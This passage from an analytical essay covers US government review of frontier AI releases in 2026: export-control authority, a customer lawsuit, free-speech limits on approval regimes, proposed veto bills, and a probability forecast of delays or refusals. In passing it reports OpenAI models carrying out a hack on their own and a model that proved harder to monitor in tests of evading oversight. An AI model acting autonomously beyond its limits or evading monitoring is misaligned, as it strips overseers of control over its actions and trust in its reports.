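The June executive order gave officials no power to refuse a model, so Lutnick used export-control law, relying on the Commerce Department's powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Export-control law also covers some technology that companies share with foreigners inside the United States.

Mayer Brown questions whether those powers cover the use of a hosted AI model. The Commerce Department had long held that a foreigner who uses software over the internet, without receiving the underlying code or technology, is not receiving an export. It said so in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate this kind of access. The bill suggests that some lawmakers think the department lacks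 that power now.

Another obstacle is that the export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The rule on military intelligence also covers particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to every foreigner.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought Lutnick had drafted the letter so badly that it might not restrict online access. He said export laws were "not a roving license to ban unsafe products", Gizmodo reported.

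The government has some reasonable answers. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities supports the fear that foreign intelligence services might use them. Officials could argue that a model that writes working attack code gives a foreign user far more than ordinary online software does. They could defend a worldwide rule by arguing that users in friendly countries might pass that code on. A pending bill is also weak evidence of what the existing law means.

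The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the federal law that usually governs how courts review agency actions. A challenger would mainly have to show that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The government has a stronger case for a short emergency restriction than for a permanent worldwide ban.

### The Legion lawsuit

No court has ruled on the June directive. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," saying it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

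Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the lawsuit.

Legion dropped the case after the government restored foreign users' access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers at the firm, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

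Courts may rarely answer that question. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, while Judge Lin took until late March to block a label the Pentagon had applied in February. Developers also have reason to avoid suing officials whose cooperation they need. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit.

### Free speech and prior restraint

If Congress gave officials a clear power to veto AI models, developers could still challenge it under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which is stopping speech before it happens. If a model or its output counts as speech, requiring permission to release it could be a prior restraint. Judges accepted a similar argument in Daniel Bernstein's 1990s encryption case, but their ruling never became binding precedent.

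Mark and Scher think approval rules can survive legal challenges because courts treat licensing differently from a direct ban on publication. To justify a ban, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", which it rarely can. In 1979, however, a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

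A licensing system can be lawful if it has clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify each refusal. If a rule has nothing to do with the content of speech, the government needs to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important public interest. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to accept many limits on software. Judges have allowed a prosecution for exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software and upheld restrictions on code that helps people make untraceable guns.

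Free-speech protection may also differ between parts of an AI system. Weights are instructions for a machine, so Mark and Scher doubt that courts would treat them as speech. They expect more protection for training algorithms, which people write and discuss, and for text that someone creates with a model.

The argument is harder to make when a safety test examines a model's answers, such as whether it will give instructions for making a biological weapon. A court might treat this as a rule about content, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think that this reasoning would extend to AI help with biological weapons, but that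 some courts might find the risk of losing control of an AI too speculative.

Critics could respond that safety training also changes what a model says about other subjects. It can worsen political bias, for example, so a rule about dangerous conduct might also restrict lawful speech.

Mark and Scher make a good case for a carefully written law, but their argument would not support a mandatory version of the current American process, in which officials use classified criteria, have no deadline for a decision and have published no appeal procedure. Mark and Scher also expect courts to require a new act of Congress, because judges are reluctant to let agencies claim major new powers without clear permission.

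### Proposals for a real veto

Under the plan in Amodei's June essay, an independent tester would check the most powerful models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model or reverse its release, but only because of those risks and with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic's accompanying framework would add fines based on a company's worldwide revenue.

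The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go further by making developers wait for approval. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Under the bill, a developer could not deploy an advanced model until it met the criteria of a new Energy Department programme, according to PYMNTS. Companies that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

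The bill would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* supports the bill as a first step, but objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally.

The two plans would probably produce different delays. Under the senators' bill, a model would have to wait if the Energy Department fell behind. Amodei's plan appears to let a model launch after testing unless officials step in.

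In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and to publish the risks they had assessed before releasing a model. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. None of these provisions requires official approval of a model.

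In July Obernolte followed with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill to establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. That month Ted Lieu, a Democrat, proposed a different "kill switch" bill after learning that OpenAI's models had carried out a hack on their own, according to his office.

### For and against a veto

The main argument for a veto is that voluntary agreements restrain only the developers that choose to cooperate. A company could ignore a tester's warning and release a dangerous model anyway.

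A law could also be fairer than the improvised process of 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, senior officials had considered mandatory licensing like the FDA's but turned to export controls in June. A law with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal could let developers plan for a refusal, even if refusals became more common.

The most serious objection is that officials could use a veto against their critics. Judge Lin's ruling gives this fear some support, although the appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation. Amodei's proposed protections would help only if courts could enforce them before a delay caused harm.

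Secrecy would make this kind of abuse harder to detect. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that denying millions of people access to AI through such an opaque process conflicts with the rule of law. Ropes & Gray notes that the public can't comment on the current criteria because they are classified. The firm adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

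Critics of licensing also worry about capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the companies it oversees. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them move between policy work and AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser, Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI. Such moves do not prove capture, but a licensing agency would have to recruit from the same small group.

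A veto could give large companies an advantage even without regulatory capture. They can more easily pay for audits and wait out long reviews, and their staff already know the officials. Ropes & Gray warns that choosing trusted partners could also give some businesses better access to the strongest models. Anthropic's proposed exemption for smaller developers would at least spare them the cost of audits.

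*Trust but Verify* recommends a more cautious approach, based on California's 2025 law on frontier AI, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check what they report. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, while acting too late could leave people exposed to serious harm. The approach would give lawmakers better evidence, but disclosure alone can't stop a release.

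Officials have already restricted AI models without formal veto power, so secrecy and political misuse are problems under the present system too. A law that allowed refusal only on narrow grounds, with a deadline and quick appeals, would reduce both. It would do less to prevent regulatory capture, and officials would still lack reliable tests for deception and loss of control. They could approve a dangerous model or block a safe one even if they followed the law.

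## Turning the record into a forecast

A forecaster can turn past decisions into a probability by asking a precise question, starting from the rate in comparable fields and updating it with the AI cases. In early December 2026, a reasonable estimate is about a 17% chance that a US government review will delay the next major American frontier model by more than 14 days or lead to its lasting refusal, and most of that is the risk of delay.

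### Rules for settling the question

Loose wording can make a forecast impossible to score. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would introduce new or expanded export controls explicitly targeting frontier AI development, and set the start and end of the period to the minute. Qualifying controls included limits on exporting model weights. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic instead kept foreigners from using two hosted models, so careful judges could have disagreed about whether it counted.

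Polymarket's *US government rescinds Claude Fable 5 foreigner ban by…?* (2026), a prediction market on when the government would lift that ban, had tighter rules. Written statements by President Trump counted, but leaks, unnamed sources and permission for selected companies did not. The rules below are partly based on these.

1. The model is the first new flagship that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or SpaceXAI announces, or confirms it has submitted for review, after 5 December 2026. A flagship is the most capable model the company plans to offer the public. Cheaper versions don't count, and neither do models for vetted partners only, such as Mythos 5.1.
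2. Release means that ordinary paying customers in the United States can use the model without anyone approving them individually.
3. The delay starts on the developer's planned release date, if it has stated one publicly. Otherwise it starts when the developer first gives selected customers access or says it is waiting for the government.
4. The developer or a named official must say that a government request, test or order caused the wait. If the developer also gives reasons of its own, the delay counts unless it says it would have waited more than 14 days anyway.
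5. A delay becomes a lasting refusal if, after 180 days, the developer has released no version of the model under any name.
6. A suspension after release does not count, and forecasters should record it separately.
7. If no qualifying model appears by 30 June 2027, the question is void.

GPT-5.6 is a useful test of these rules. On 26 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was launching in limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This establishes 26 June as the planned date for public release. The public release came 13 days later, so the delay was two days too short to count as a yes.

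Fable 5 also counts as a no, because Anthropic released it on schedule and the government suspended it afterwards. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for its own safety work, and rule 4 excludes such delays. So none of the eight flagship releases from June to early December is a known yes.

### Updating a prior with eight releases

The beta-binomial update is the standard way to combine a borrowed rate with a small number of new cases. The forecaster first expresses the borrowed rate as a prior, Beta(*a*, *b*). The prior's average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it has roughly the same weight as *a* + *b* real cases. After *x* events in *n* new cases, the estimate becomes (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

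Export officials formally deny about 2% of applications. If a forecaster gives that rate as much weight as a record of 20 AI releases, *a* is 2% of 20, or 0.4, and *b* is the remaining 19.6. Adding the eight actual releases, which had no lasting refusals, gives an estimated chance of lasting refusal of 0.4/28, or 1.4% per release.

The chance of at least one lasting refusal in the next ten releases is then about 12%. Treating them as ten separate risks of exactly 1.4% would give 13%, which is slightly too high because the true rate is unknown. If the rate is high, several refusals will tend to fall in the same set of ten, which leaves more sets with none.

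The choice of denominator hardly affects this result. Counting only the five releases that definitely came after the August framework gives 1.6%, and adding the three restricted Mythos models to the eight gives 1.3%. A single hidden refusal would matter much more, since one refusal in nine models would raise the estimate to 4.8%.

### Which prior, and how much weight

The forecast depends more on which field supplies the prior than on how many releases are counted. Each row below gives the prior the weight of 20 releases, then updates it with the record of no refusals in eight releases.

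| Source of the prior | Prior rate | Updated rate per release | At least one in the next 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences, formal denials | 2% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Reactors, one of 18 applications | 5.6% | 4.0% | 30% |
| Medicines, leaving out every drug with an efficacy problem | 6% | 4.3% | 32% |
| Medicines, including those with both efficacy and safety problems | 16% | 11.4% | 65% |

Export licensing deserves the most weight because it is the closest match to AI review and the source of the powers used in June. But its 2% refusal rate is probably too low for a product as sensitive as a frontier model, since it leaves out applications that officials returned and covers many ordinary goods. The approval record for medicines shows what might happen if Congress required approval before release.

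A reasonable compromise is to put half the weight on exports, a quarter on reactors and a quarter on the 16% figure for medicines, which gives an average refusal rate of 6.4% before any AI evidence. The eight AI releases, none of which was refused, change both the weights and the rates. The chance of eight releases without a refusal was 87% under the export prior, 68% under the reactor prior and 31% under the medicines prior. The weight on exports therefore rises to 64%, and the weight on medicines falls to 11%. The combined estimate is 3.2% per release, with a 22% chance of at least one lasting refusal in the next ten.

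Giving the prior the weight of 20 cases is also a judgment. The main study of medicines covered 302 drugs, but counting each drug as one AI release would make the drug data far outweigh the AI data. The updated rate is 6% if the 16% prior counts as five releases and 15% if it counts as 100. A forecaster should choose the weight before seeing how it changes the answer.

### The chance of a long delay

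Delay needs its own calculation because it is much more common than lasting refusal and has different causes. A missing test result or a backlog of cases can hold up a model that officials do not want to block.

Drug approvals and foreign takeover reviews suggest a prior of about 25% for a delay. In the study of 302 drugs, the Food and Drug Administration first refused and later approved 71, or 24%, and the shortest delay was 47 days. In 2025 companies withdrew and refiled 25% of their notices about foreign takeovers, which restarted the review.

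This prior should count for less than the one for refusals, perhaps the weight of eight releases. An AI developer can add a filter within days, so a similar objection might cause a wait of less than two weeks. The prior is therefore Beta(2, 6). None of the eight observed releases was delayed by more than 14 days, so the estimate is 2/16, or 12.5%. The 90% range for the underlying rate is wide, from about 2% to 28%, because there are only eight cases.

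The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the definition and to the choice of prior. If the threshold were ten days, GPT-5.6 would count and the estimate would rise to 19%. Someone who cares about uninterrupted access would also count the suspension of Fable 5, which raises it to 25%. In the record of rocket-launch licences, officials at first turned down one of eight projects, which would support a prior of 12.5% and an estimate of only about 6%.

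Delay and lasting refusal are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. A 12.5% chance of delay and a 3.2% chance of lasting refusal give about a 16% chance of one or the other.

### One policy change affects every model

The calculation so far assumes that officials' attitude to AI stays roughly the same from one release to the next. But a new commerce secretary, a new law or a serious cyberattack could change the odds for every developer at once.

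Suppose there is a 10% chance that the government adopts a strict regime and refuses 30% of models, and a 90% chance that it refuses only 1%. The average risk of refusal for each model is then 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%. This is close to the 3.2% from the blended prior, but the risk over several releases is quite different.

| Over the next 10 models | Two possible regimes | Independent risks of 3.9% |
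|---|---|---|
| Expected number of refusals | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Chance of at least one | 18% | 33% |
| Chance of three or more | 6.2% | 0.6% |

With two regimes, most refusals would come in the same bad period, so at least one refusal is less likely, but three or more are about ten times as likely. An investor with stakes in several AI companies, or a business that keeps a second supplier in case the first loses access, should worry more about the chance of three or more refusals than about the average.

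The first refusal would raise the probability that the strict regime was in force from 10% to 77%, and the risk for the next model from 3.9% to 23%. A forecaster who assumed independent risks would leave the next model's risk unchanged.

The eight releases are good evidence that no strict regime exists yet, but they are of very little use in predicting whether one will begin. If officials were refusing 30% of models, eight clearances in a row would have had only a 6% chance. The 10% in the example should therefore mean the chance of a future change to a strict regime. That chance can't be estimated precisely, but such changes do happen. The US government paused its funding of risky pathogen research twice in just over a decade, and China twice stopped licensing video games. In Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), 18 forecasters put the chance of a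 formal US veto over frontier AI before 2028 at 10%. A veto would not necessarily lead to a 30% refusal rate, so the match with the example is only a rough check.

### Adjusting for what the count leaves out

Developers' own caution should lower the estimate somewhat. OpenAI's safety work on GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's postponement of its next frontier model both give officials less to object to, and neither delay counts toward *x*.

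Some official objections may also come too early to produce a measurable delay, because a company that agrees on a release date with officials beforehand can then meet it. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government as a condition of Fable 5's return.

Rising capability, however, raises the estimate of refusals and delays, because officials have mostly intervened over hacking skills. Forecasts may underestimate those skills. Epoch AI, a research group, found that a survey's median forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate on most AI tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. Models may also become harder to check. OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

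Still, more capable models do not always face longer reviews. Astra reached the public within days of its announcement despite its "critical" rating for hacking risk, while the less capable GPT-5.6 waited 13 days. Officials may care more about how far a model is ahead of its rivals than about how capable it is in absolute terms.

Applying these adjustments to the odds keeps the resulting probability between 0 and 100%. A 16% probability means odds of about 0.19 to 1. Multiplying by 1.5 for rising capability and by 0.75 for self-screening gives 0.21 to 1, or a probability of 17%. Both multipliers are guesses. Halving the odds for self-screening, with no adjustment for capability, would give about 9%, while doubling them for capability, with no adjustment for self-screening, would give 27%.

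A forecast needs to treat missing data separately because the framework is still secret. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Outsiders could then at least count the models that meet the threshold.

The government's role has not been established for six of the eight releases. If each of the six had a 10% chance of having involved an undisclosed long official delay, the expected number of delays would rise from zero to 0.6, and the estimated probability of a delay would rise by almost four percentage points. The probability that the government causes a long delay or a lasting refusal, whether or not this becomes public, would then be about 21%. But a delay counts under the question's rules only if there is a public statement about its cause,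 so a secret delay would still resolve as no. The 17% estimate is therefore the right one for betting on the question, though 21% is more useful to a company deciding how much slack to put in its plans.

### How forecasts of the 2026 disputes scored

Traders did not predict the end of the Fable 5 suspension well. The Brier score measures this kind of accuracy by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where yes is 1 and no is 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

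On 15 June, three days into the suspension, traders on Polymarket thought a return by 1 July was likely, according to CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). Prices on the rival exchange Kalshi were somewhat lower around 17 June. Orrery (2026), which tracks Polymarket, reported on 1 July that the price of a return by 3 July had risen 74.9 points in a day to 99 cents, so it must have been about 24 cents the day before. The rows below for 15 and 30 June show Polymarket prices, and those for 17 June show Kalshi prices.

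| Date of price | Access restored | Price | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | By 22 June | 59.5% | No | 0.35 |
| 15 June | By 1 July | 78.5% | Yes | 0.05 |
| About 17 June | Before 1 July | 57% | No | 0.32 |
| About 17 June | Before 10 July | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| About 17 June | Before 17 July | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| 30 June | By 3 July | 24% | Yes | 0.58 |

The average is 0.245, barely better than answering 50% every time. But all six prices concern one event, so they are a poor basis for judging the markets in general.

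In the last row, traders were fairly confident of a quick return in mid-June but lost confidence as the dispute dragged on. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, they gave it only about a one in four chance, because they could not see how close the private talks were to a settlement. News from inside the government can make a forecast obsolete within hours, so a forecaster without access to it should avoid very high or low probabilities for short periods.

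The table also shows why a forecast's wording matters. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, so a forecast of "by 1 July" was right and one of "before 1 July" was wrong. Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) made its deadline clear by setting it at 11:59 pm Eastern time. But it confusingly described Fable 5 as "also known as" Claude Mythos, although Mythos 5 was a separate product that returned to some customers five days before Fable 5.

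Forecasts about other companies were thinner, with only a handful of traders in each market. In mid-June, traders on Manifold, which uses play money, gave a 20% chance that something comparable would happen to an OpenAI model by the end of the year. The question deliberately let the judge decide what counted as comparable. Traders in another Manifold market, *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, put the chance at 40%, although only a legal requirement would count. That question also covered xAI, but adding one company hardly seems enough to double the chance of a stricter outcome.

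Within two weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A judge could reasonably call that comparable to Anthropic's case, so the first market could resolve to yes. A voluntary request does not meet the second market's terms, so that market could resolve to no unless something else happens before 31 December.

A similar problem affects a larger forecast, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, in which 820 forecasters put the probability for 2026 at 21%. The site listed the "watered down" executive order as a reason for a lower figure. To count, a law or order had to introduce at least one new safety requirement for private AI companies, according to Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, but the June order made testing voluntary. Someone could therefore correctly predict that officials would gain influence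 over AI releases and still get this question wrong.

### Whether any past case is comparable

American AI review may be too new to have a valid reference class, which would weaken all these calculations. The beta-binomial method assumes that past and future cases share one underlying rate. But officials improvised the June interventions, wrote a secret framework in August and could change it at any time. Drugs and reactors, by contrast, went through public processes with legal standards. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested. If decisions depend on favouritism, a forecaster may learn little about a model's chances of clearance from the quality of its safeguards.

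This is a good reason to distrust a precise answer, but people still have to make an estimate. A company that books advertising for launch day has in effect assumed that a long delay is unlikely, and one that signs up a second AI supplier has assumed the opposite. Writing down a prior lets others see and challenge such assumptions.

The estimate also depends on how much weight the cases borrowed from medicines and takeovers get. If the 25% prior for delay counts as only two releases instead of eight, the estimate falls from 12.5% to 5%. If it counts as 50, the estimate rises to 22%. Someone who thinks medicines and takeovers are almost irrelevant would use the smaller weight, but a single new delay would then raise the estimate from 5% to about 14%.

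The objection applies most strongly to the chance of a strict regime. Forecasters can't estimate that chance by counting routine decisions, and most of the risk of several refusals depends on it. They should state it separately and revise it when the politics change, even if no new model has come up for review.

### Signs that should change the estimate

The table starts from the 17% estimate. The first three changes follow from the calculations above, and the others are rough judgments.

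| Sign | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Five more flagships reach the public without a long official delay | About 14% |
| The government delays one flagship by more than 14 days | About 23% |
| Records show that it had already delayed one of the eight | About 24% |
| The government lastingly refuses a model | About 40% |
| Congress requires approval before release | 35–50% |
| A major attack involves a publicly available frontier model | 35–50% |
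| Officials ask the developer in question for a limited launch | About 50% |
| A binding 30-day limit lets developers release if officials are late | About 10% |
| The White House publicly turns against restricting releases | About 12% |

A request for a limited launch would be the most useful sign for a particular model. The one known precedent lasted 13 days, so the next could easily end on either side of the 14-day line. If a law required approval, the record of drug approvals would become much more relevant, since regulators still turn down up to a third of novel drugs at the first attempt. After a major attack, the main danger would be a general pause, which could delay even a model with excellent safeguards. Anthropic already urged federal pauses in AI training when it announced its own delay in November, CyberScoop reported.

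Political pressure also runs in the other direction. In June David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). His remarks alone should lower the estimate by no more than a point or two, because officials kept GPT-5.6 restricted for another ten days after that report. A written policy limiting when the Commerce Department could use export controls against a model would justify a larger cut.

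Forecasters should not simply add these changes together. A major attack might lead to a new law and then to the first lasting refusal, and someone who raised the estimate fully for each would count much of the same evidence three times.
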